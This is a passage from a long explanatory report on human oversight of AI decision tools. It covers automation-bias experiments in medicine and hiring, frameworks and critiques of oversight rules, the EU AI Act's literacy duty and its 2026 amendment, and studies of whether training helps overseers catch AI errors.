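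When working alone, the clinicians also made about twice as many mistakes on the scans that the AI misread as on the others. Some scans are hard to read, and a second reader adds less when both readers struggle with the same ones.

The researchers had warned these clinicians not to rely on the AI completely. The clinicians had also seen examples of its mistakes and could see its confidence level for each answer. Yet when the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, none thought the AI had misled them. An employer therefore cannot find out whether its staff have automation bias just by asking them.

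Wrong advice did far more damage in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A hospital would probably not keep using a product that was wrong so often, so the experiment is better evidence of how doctors react to bad advice than of how often they receive it.

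Warnings and explanations do not reliably help overseers catch AI errors. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan, in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when it also explained its predictions. The bank's recruiter might likewise read the reasons for a bad score and accept it anyway.

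### Earlier research on people and AI together

A better AI system may not make its overseer more effective. In a 2022 field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that those with a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. The recruiters with the weaker AI had more reason to keep checking it.

A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than 100 studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues at Swansea and Bristol, summarises its results:

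- On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, whether that was the person or the AI.
- The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. In tasks that involved creating something, there were gains.
- Where the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance. Where it was not, the combination did better than either.

*Humanwashing* concludes that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This conclusion is stronger than the results require, because a strong AI with a weak reviewer can do worse than the same AI alone and still do better than a person without AI. The knee study is an exception to the pattern, since its AI was slightly more accurate than the average clinician and the combination was more accurate than either.

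Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight. Suppose a recruiter overrides ten good rankings but stops one fault that would have excluded every graduate of a foreign university. The recruiter may have lowered the tool's average accuracy and still prevented its most serious harm.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to explain why oversight fails. They start from the idea that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

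- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them no such power.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide what to do and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders does not meet this condition.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use the override to push people of colour down the list.

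Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a factory robot may need a different kind of overseer from a hiring tool. But all four conditions are necessary. For example, giving a recruiter more time does little good if nobody has told them what errors the tool makes.

None of the experiments measured the four conditions directly, so the following table is an interpretation of their results.

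| Experiment | Weakest condition | Why |
|---|---|---|
| JRC, hiring and lending | Fitting intentions | The pay rewarded good performers, and the professionals' own preferences kept influencing their choices |
| University of Washington, CVs | Epistemic access | Participants did not know about the bias and saw too few cases to find a pattern |
| Knee scans | Epistemic access | Clinicians could not always recognise bad advice and did not notice that it had misled them |
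| Mammograms | Epistemic access, perhaps self-control | Ten correct suggestions in a row gave radiologists a reason to stop checking |
| Dell'Acqua, recruiters | Self-control | Recruiters with a better AI made less effort |

The table omits causal power because everyone in these experiments could freely reject the advice. At work, a manager may question each override, or the tool may hide most of the files from the overseer. The experiments may therefore make oversight look easier than it is. But they may also understate how hard people try when a mistake could harm a real patient or applicant.

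Sterz and colleagues describe how the work environment affects the four conditions. Time pressure can prevent an overseer from understanding a case and, in extreme cases, from acting at all. If a system works well for months, an overseer may reasonably turn to other tasks and develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Making overseers answer for their decisions may keep them attentive, but it can also discourage them from intervening. For example, a recruiter who has to file a report after every override may let a bad ranking stand.

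The bank's recruiter also has conflicting roles, because an overseer should prevent unfair rejections and a member of the personnel department should invite only the strongest candidates. The recruiter cannot fully do both if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The JRC's interviews suggest that many professionals would put the employer first.

### Green's case against oversight rules

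Ben Green, whose warning about agencies escaping accountability came up in connection with liability, makes the best-known argument against relying on human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
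2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore fail to protect the people affected.
4. They also make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the overseer.

A rule requiring human oversight can do more harm than no rule if it leads agencies to adopt unreliable tools and the overseers miss the errors. Suppose a city would have rejected an unreliable tool for detecting benefit fraud, but buys it because an official will check every case. If the official then misses most of the tool's errors, people will suffer harm that they would have avoided had the city not relied on oversight.

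The experiments only partly support the second step. Biased advice influenced people in both hiring studies, but the clinicians in the knee study caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors. None of them tests the last step, which depends on what an agency would have done without an overseer. If the city would have bought the tool anyway, even a weak check might prevent some harm. To test this step, researchers would have to study how agencies decide to buy such systems.

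Green proposes that institutions take over the main responsibility for controlling algorithms, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

The Slovak tax authority would have failed both stages, because it introduced its risk scoring without a debate in parliament and without having to prove that inspectors could recognise a bad score. Green's first stage is stricter than the Slovak Constitutional Court's ruling, which required officials to know a system's weaknesses but did not require an experiment to show that this knowledge helped them.

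Green's proposal would also shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show beforehand that human oversight of a system works, whereas now someone who objects to the system often has to show that the oversight fails. Requiring this of the agency is reasonable when a system could deprive people of income or liberty. It is harder to justify for a minor fee, where the test might cost more than the errors.

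Waiting for evidence also carries a risk. The JRC's professionals discriminated without any AI, and the fair AI reduced their gender bias. An agency that delayed a similar system for two years would leave its existing human bias in place. A fair test should therefore compare the proposed arrangement with how officials decide now, not with a perfect decision-maker.

Green's proposal concerns government, so it would not cover our bank, which as a private employer has no electorate to approve its hiring tool. But a regulator could still ask the bank for evidence that its recruiters catch errors.

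### Where oversight does help

Defenders of human oversight can point to cases where it works. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators found automated systems' errors. The officials who check airline passengers' data also rejected most of the software's matches, though they may not have rejected the right ones.

Some of the gains come from limiting what people do. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a short list of answers, long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. A person picks from the list unless it has only one answer, in which case the system decides alone. In certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to stay within the list than when they could choose freely. But Article 14 requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to disregard its output, so a seller might have to give up some accuracy to comply.

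The knee study used its data to simulate hiding the AI's answer on scans where that answer was more likely to mislead a clinician than to help. In the simulation, this reduced automation bias by about 42%. The study did not test the approach with clinicians, who might have behaved differently when the AI gave no answer on those scans.

### Fairness, dignity and accountability

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, connect it to fairness in three ways. A person may correct discrimination, can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot, and may respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor results and learns that the student is caring for siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline, while a system that applied the same standard to everyone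 would penalise the student.

Dignity is a related reason. The rejected applicant may want a person to consider the application even if the decision stays the same, because someone who can listen and give reasons treats the applicant as more than a set of data.

These are good reasons to involve people, but they do not excuse poor oversight. A recruiter who spends 18 seconds on a file cannot show empathy, and an applicant gains no dignity from a review in which nobody read the application. The JRC's professionals believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI, but their discretion also let their own preferences affect the result.

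According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of the four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer who fails because one of these three is missing is therefore not morally responsible for the failure. This means an employer cannot defend an ineffective check by saying that it at least makes somebody accountable, unless the accountable party is the employer.

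Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still consider oversight worthwhile as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. But they find that the AI Act only partly supports the purposes they describe, because it contains too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

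### One safeguard among several

An imperfect overseer's value depends on whether other safeguards stay in place. Suppose a ranking tool would wrongly reject 40 applicants a year, and a recruiter catches three in ten of its wrongful rejections. If the seller tests the tool for bias and corrects faults that account for 30 of the 40, the recruiter reduces the remaining ten to seven. If the seller skips the tests because a recruiter will check the results, 28 people are wrongly rejected.

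The AI Act does not allow a seller to use human oversight in place of other safeguards, but Green's objection is still relevant whenever a company or an authority treats oversight that way.

The JRC's results also suggest starting with the quality of the AI's advice. The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI about equally often, so the quality of the advice made more difference than their ability to judge it. But Gaudeul and colleagues don't think a fair AI is enough, because people can reintroduce bias when they override it. They recommend checking the final decisions as well as the software, including those where someone overruled it. At the bank, that would mean examining whom the recruiter moved up the list as well as whom the tool put at the bottom.

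## What do AI literacy rules require?

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies to help their staff understand AI, but since 27 July 2026 it has not required them to bring anyone up to a particular level. The duty covers many more people than the rules on human oversight but sets a much lower standard. For example, a bank can fulfil it and still have a recruiter who cannot tell when the tool that ranks applicants is wrong.

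### Whose literacy counts

Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and to know about AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. How much people need to know depends on their rights and obligations under the Act.

Article 4 covers only the staff of a provider or deployer and other people who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. If the bank pays an agency to screen applicants, the agency's recruiters count too. According to the National Law Review, a company can train such people itself or put the requirement in its contract with their employer. The definition of AI literacy also mentions affected persons, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them, so a rejected applicant has no right under it to learn how ranking tools work.

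The duty extends beyond high-risk systems, but Cabral (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Minho, argues that it does not reach every AI system. The definition ties literacy to rights and obligations under the Act, and Cabral finds none for systems that are not prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency rules, such as, perhaps, a spam filter. On this reading, neither the definition nor Article 4 can apply to those systems. The argument is somewhat circular, because Article 4 is itself an obligation under the Act. The preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendments also describes the original duty as one on "all providers and deployers of AI systems". The bank's ranking tool is high-risk, so Article 4 covers it on either view.

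### From a sufficient level to supportive measures

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result from an obligation of means. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by noon has an obligation of result, and breaches it by arriving at one o'clock, however hard the courier tried. A doctor usually has an obligation of means, which is to treat the patient carefully, so a patient who stays ill has a claim only if the treatment was careless.

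The first version of Article 4, which applied from 2 February 2025, lay between the two. Companies had to act to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. "Ensure" and "sufficient level" described a result, but "to their best extent" excused a company that had done all it could. An authority could have asked whether the recruiter knew enough and, if not, whether the bank had done its best.

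Under the current version, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This is an obligation of means, so an authority can now judge only the bank's measures.

Both versions require a company to consider its staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the AI, and the people on whom they will use it. If the bank shows every employee the same video about writing chatbot instructions, it arguably breaches either version, because it has ignored the recruiter's work and the applicants it affects.

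The versions differ if the bank runs a good workshop on hiring software but the recruiter fails the quiz. The first version would probably have required a second session, since that was well within the bank's "best extent", but under the current one the bank has probably done enough.

### The compromise of May 2026

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have moved the AI literacy duty from companies to the Commission and the member states. They would have encouraged companies to provide a sufficient level of literacy, but companies could have ignored this encouragement. The proposal kept the separate training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems.

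On 13 March 2026, the Council adopted a position that largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament. Five days later, two parliamentary committees adopted a report under which companies would still have a duty to their staff, and public authorities would also promote AI literacy in society.

Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as a "binding obligation of means" that falls between the Council's "purely voluntary model" and Parliament's "more prescriptive formulation". The result seems much closer to Parliament's position. According to Niestadt's summary, Parliament's committees wanted companies to "support the improvement" of their staff's AI literacy, which is hardly stricter than the final wording.

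The voluntary model had the more ambitious target because it would have encouraged companies to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy, whereas the final law requires them to act without setting a level they must reach.

### Was the change justified?

The Commission argued that no single solution could suit every company, that the duty especially burdened smaller firms, and that literacy should be a priority whether or not the law demands it. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, supported its proposal. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the literacy change to save businesses €222.75 million. That is more than half of the total savings from its AI amendments, which might reach roughly €430 million a year at most. The literacy estimate assumed no duty on companies, so the final law should save less.

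The first version already told companies to adapt their measures to their staff and systems, so the claim about a single solution is weak. The European Commission's guidance on that version, *AI literacy questions and answers*, advised companies with high-risk systems to consider additional measures and warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might often be "ineffective and insufficient".

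Uncertainty was a better reason for change. The Act did not define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements had to work out what that meant for its three employees. The new text is no more specific about what companies should do, but a bakery that makes a sensible effort no longer has to worry about whether its employees learned enough.

The literacy duty matters for companies that would otherwise do nothing, and it adds little burden for companies that already train their staff well. The argument that literacy should be a priority anyway is therefore not a reason to remove the duty.

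The EDPB, the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommended keeping a duty on companies to ensure AI literacy (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the Commission's proposal, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the words "sufficient level". The final law only partly follows the EDPB and EDPS recommendation, and it drops the words "sufficient level".

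The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of its proposal. It described the amendments as technical and saw no alternative policies worth comparing. But there were at least three options for AI literacy, since the institutions later negotiated over a strict duty, a lighter duty and no duty.

### What public authorities must do

The amended article also gives tasks to public bodies:

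- The Commission and the member states must support companies' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises.
- The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply on the Act's official information website.
- The European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

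Article 4 sets no deadline for any of this. According to the preamble, support could include training courses, information and exchanges of good practice. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German learning platform, notes that the preamble lists two existing frameworks as possible models. One describes the digital skills citizens need, and the other covers AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither seems likely to help a bank decide what its recruiters should know about ranking applicants.

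Some examples are older than the amendment. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes a repository of more than 40 literacy programmes run by companies and public bodies. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate the programmes. The bank could use the repository for ideas, but a company that copies a programme is not presumed to comply.

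The most detailed advice on the new wording comes from a national regulator, Germany's Federal Network Agency. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* recommends that organisations identify who uses which systems and at what risk, design measures for those people, and then keep records, evaluate the results and repeat the training when needed. It suggests content in three stages:

1. Basic knowledge of data and AI, including general opportunities and risks.
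2. The organisation's legal role, and the technology and specific risks of the systems it uses.
3. Training for particular jobs.

The agency does not require certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer. Its guidance lists the same recommended steps twice, once for supporting literacy and once, in an apparently older list, for ensuring it. The amendment may therefore change little in practice for a company that took the first version seriously. The guidance links to the Commission's webinar, repository and answers but mentions no recommendations from the Board, which suggests the Board had not yet adopted any.

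### The recruiter as employee and as overseer

When a bank assigns a recruiter to oversee its ranking tool, the recruiter comes under two rules. Article 4 applies because the recruiter is one of many employees who use AI, while Article 26(2), which requires deployers to choose competent and supported overseers, covers the recruiter as the person who may have to stop the tool.

| | Article 4: general literacy | Article 26(2): the overseer's competence |
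|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Providers and deployers | Deployers |
| Which systems | AI systems generally | High-risk AI systems |
| Standard | Measures that support literacy, with no guaranteed level | An overseer who has the necessary competence, training and authority |
| What the recruiter might learn | Ranking tools can discriminate, and a precise score can still be wrong | This tool undervalues foreign qualifications, and a faulty run can be stopped from this screen |
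| When it applies to recruitment tools | Since 2 February 2025, in its current form since 27 July 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |

Cabral explains that an overseer needs deeper and more specialised knowledge than other staff. Article 26(2) is therefore closer to the Slovak Constitutional Court's demand that officials know a system's weaknesses. It is also closer to an obligation of result, because compliance depends on whether the bank has assigned a competent person. A course certificate would not show that the recruiter can recognise a bad score.

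The sentence about not guaranteeing anyone's level of AI literacy applies only to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. Once Article 26(2) applies, the bank cannot use that sentence to defend choosing an overseer who does not understand the tool.

Overseers still need general AI literacy. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), a legal blog's summary of the Commission's answers, states that having a human in the loop does not exempt a company from the training. Overseers need it more than others, since they cannot genuinely oversee a system they do not understand.

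Of the two rules, only Article 4 applies to the bank until December 2027. That could remain true for longer if the tool is already on the market by then, because the high-risk rules will not cover it unless its design changes significantly. Until the high-risk rules apply, the bank could satisfy the AI Act with a reasonable workshop on hiring software, even if nobody told the recruiter about this tool's problem with foreign qualifications.

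Data-protection law partly fills the gap. Cabral notes that the GDPR's accountability rules may require an organisation to train staff who use AI to process personal data. The bank uses AI this way when it ranks applicants. If its recruiter is untrained, the bank will also find it harder to show that a person took a real part in its decisions.

### Who enforces Article 4?

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty against most companies. The Commission said they would start on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The stricter version of the duty had gone out of force a week earlier, so no authority enforced it during the almost 18 months it was law. Private claims were possible during that time, as Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* pointed out.

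The Act's list of fines does not mention Article 4. Cabral calls it strange to create an obligation without a fine, and doubts that authorities will make Article 4 a priority. Member states must still provide penalties for every infringement of the Act, but the penalties may be warnings or other non-monetary measures. The bank might therefore face a fine in one country and a warning in another for the same failure.

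The July 2026 amendments created an exception for some developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. It can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, up to the same limit that applies to breaches of Articles 16 and 26. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model could therefore receive an EU fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy. If a bank uses that chatbot to screen applicants and neglects its recruiters' AI literacy, it remains under national supervision.

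Poor literacy could also count against the bank in a lawsuit. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that it may breach a duty of care, especially if it results in harm. But Cabral expects claimants to struggle to prove damage and causation.

The German agency advises organisations to record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part. These records help the bank prove it complied with Article 4. But if they show that a workshop covered the tool's problem with foreign qualifications, they also prove that the bank knew about the problem when it rejected the applicant.

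## Does training make overseers better at correcting AI?

Training can get people to check an AI system's output more often, but it does not reliably make them better at recognising wrong answers. The more promising courses teach people where a system fails and let them practise on examples. General advice to be sceptical can lead people to reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

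In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models (the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

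*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Use of ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Trained doctors should have been able to identify the errors, according to the trial's public registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

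Doctors in the trial still lost 14 points when given bad advice, despite 20 hours of training. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial did not measure whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same number of points or more.

The 14-point gap reflects more than automation bias, since doctors who received a wrong recommendation also went without a right one. Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was sound, and in 76.1% when half of it was flawed. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, a rough calculation suggests that the second group was still right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of those correct diagnoses probably came from doctors who never looked at ChatGPT's answer, so they do not prove that the doctors spotted the errors.

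An earlier trial by the same university measured the value of giving trained doctors access to a model, not the value of the training itself. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 58 doctors took a 20-hour course, which according to LUMS included how to recognise an AI's mistakes. Those who could then use the model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources.

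There is a better argument for training in the contrast between this result and *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the performance of 50 doctors who had not taken such a course. Training may explain the difference, but the two trials also used different models, doctors and cases. Even the trained doctors did not get the full benefit of the model, which scored 11.5 points higher alone than they did with it.

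### Knowledge, trust and discernment

Training might change how much people know about AI, how much they trust it, or their discernment, which is how well they can tell a right output from a wrong one. Oversight depends on discernment, but many studies measure only knowledge and trust. For example, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues) tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Compared with a control group, Australian adults who saw either one knew more about ChatGPT, trusted it less and were less inclined to ask it risky questions. The trial measured what people intended to ask, so it cannot show whether they would have recognised a wrong answer.

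Psychologists separate discernment from trust with signal detection theory, a method of measuring how well people distinguish between two kinds of thing. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that someone accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones. Discernment is then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones has a *d′* of zero. If that person becomes more suspicious and accepts only 40% of each, *d′* is still zero. It rises only when the person treats right and wrong recommendations more differently than before.

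*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 final-year school pupils in Estonia. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while a control group read only a general introduction. All the pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

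| | General introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Difference | 25 points | 14 points |

The pupils who read the literacy text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They accepted slightly fewer wrong recommendations, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They also accepted fewer right recommendations, and that drop was larger and statistically significant. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.7 for the control group and 0.4 for the group that read the text. The experiment had too few pupils to rule out a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that four minutes of reading improved discernment.

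Telling people to be suspicious did not help in a German experiment. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online classify images with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice became much worse for part of the experiment. People told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice performed worse than people given neutral instructions. In TRR 318's summary, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, Peters explains that the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice.

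Overseers can learn more about AI without getting better at spotting its errors, because general facts about AI do not show which results in a particular batch are wrong. A recruiter who learns that ranking tools make mistakes may trust every score a little less, but still does not know which of today's 200 scores are wrong. To find out, the recruiter needs information about the applicants from outside the tool and enough expertise to interpret it.

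More knowledge may make people too confident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Employers should therefore not judge a training course by asking participants how much they have learned.

### Instruction that changed what people did

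Results are better when a course includes practice. In Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues' *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. They discussed common faults in a chatbot's answers, predicted whether a question would produce a good answer, and revised the question if it did not. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, and half of these suggestions left out important information.

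The 76 pupils from the workshop behaved differently from 40 who had not attended:

- They accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% in the control group.
- After accepting an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28%.
- They judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.
- Their final answers scored slightly higher, with 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

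This is the most direct evidence here that a short course can improve discernment, but the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than two days.

The experiment also shows that intervening without training can do harm. When pupils in the control group replaced a well-written question with their own, their answers got worse, while pupils from the workshop saw no similar decline. A recruiter who overrides a sound ranking without knowing its basis takes the same risk.

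The experiment closest to the bank's situation is *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), in which participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some were told that it could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but those told about their responsibility did not. This matters because telling recruiters they are responsible costs a bank nothing and looks good in its records.

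Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may have been better at both. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites this experiment, among others, to support its conclusion that information about errors has not clearly protected people's decisions from wrong advice.

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, which they could judge by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave them systematically biased advice. Afterwards, participants classified more samples without the AI.

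In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but the students who read about errors followed less wrong advice and were less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. The third included people who worked without AI from the start, and they made fewer mistakes than people who had both the AI and the warning, so the warning reduced the harm from a biased system but did not remove it.

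A warning helped in this experiment, but a call for scepticism did not help in Peters and Scharlau's. One possible reason is that anybody who looked carefully at the tissue samples could see that the advice was wrong, whereas the German participants had to learn complicated rules about shapes or tell real photographs from generated ones. A warning can make people look again, but this helps only if they can then recognise the mistake.

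Earlier studies that Puppart and Aru summarise only partly fit this explanation. In Chiang and Yin's study, a short text explaining that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, but it also told people when to be careful. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so brief general instruction sometimes works.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving people feedback on their own errors. The nearest evidence comes from studies cited by Vicente and Matute, in which people who saw a system fail early followed its advice less. They may then avoid a system that is usually right. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and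 resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently.

### Expertise in the job itself

People who are good at a task without AI tend to cope better with bad advice about it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of participants' X-ray readings by 4.8 percentage points overall, but by 9.6 points among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and doctors on ear infections. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right. Experienced doctors were therefore better at telling when the AI was right, and did not just trust it less.

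These studies compare people who already differed in experience, so they do not prove that a course would have the same effect. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderate experience also gave radiologists little advantage over beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the moderately experienced group's accuracy fell from 81% to 25%.

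A course about AI may therefore not be the most useful one for the bank. A recruiter who knows what a Brazilian accounting degree is worth can see that the tool has scored it too low, even without knowing how the tool works. Someone who understands machine learning but not foreign degrees would miss the error.

### What training can and cannot supply

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight show how much a course could achieve at the bank.

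| Condition | What a course can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Show the recruiter how to override a score and stop the tool | Give permission to do so, or open files that the tool hides |
| Epistemic access | Teach the tool's known faults and how to judge an application without it | Provide time to read the application, or reveal faults the seller has concealed |
| Self-control | Build habits, such as forming a view before looking at the score | Prevent exhaustion after the 150th file |
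| Fitting intentions | Explain why unfair rejections matter | Change a bonus that rewards speed |

Training helps most with epistemic access and perhaps a little with self-control, but it does little for the other conditions. For example, a recruiter who has learned that the tool undervalues foreign degrees may still accept its scores if a manager questions every override.

Working conditions can also undo what people have learned. Lahore University of Management Sciences lists time pressure, fatigue and incentives among the factors that worsen automation bias. Better incentives do not fully solve the problem. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Among people using the AI, paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right.

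Oversight needs authority, time and a tool that shows the relevant information as well as literacy, so the claim that literacy makes oversight meaningful is too strong. Even the best course would give no extra time to a recruiter who has 18 seconds per applicant.

### Is literacy the core of oversight?

In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) object that laws demand effective oversight without treating it as a capacity that people have to develop. They would teach it at every level, from schools to professional training, and include ethical judgement and self-awareness because they consider ordinary AI literacy too narrow. They make an economic argument that regulators have to keep revising technical rules and audits, while good judgement remains useful when the technology changes. They also point out that most people meet AI in everyday life, where no employer has designed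 a review process. Their framework is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, treat AI literacy as a practical regulatory tool. They share Green's worry that a weak human check makes a system look legitimate, and they count a lack of training among the causes of weak checks. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) suggests that literacy might help because students who know more about AI, though they do not use it less, put more effort into checking what it produces. The study did not randomly assign students to training, so those who checked more may have been more careful to begin with.

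Others argue that the system and the job matter more than training. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias has technical, psychological, social and normative causes, and training addresses only some of them. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded students' tests in their own areas of expertise. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for clearer responsibilities, more insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful role in the work and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not test whether these changes would help them catch more errors.

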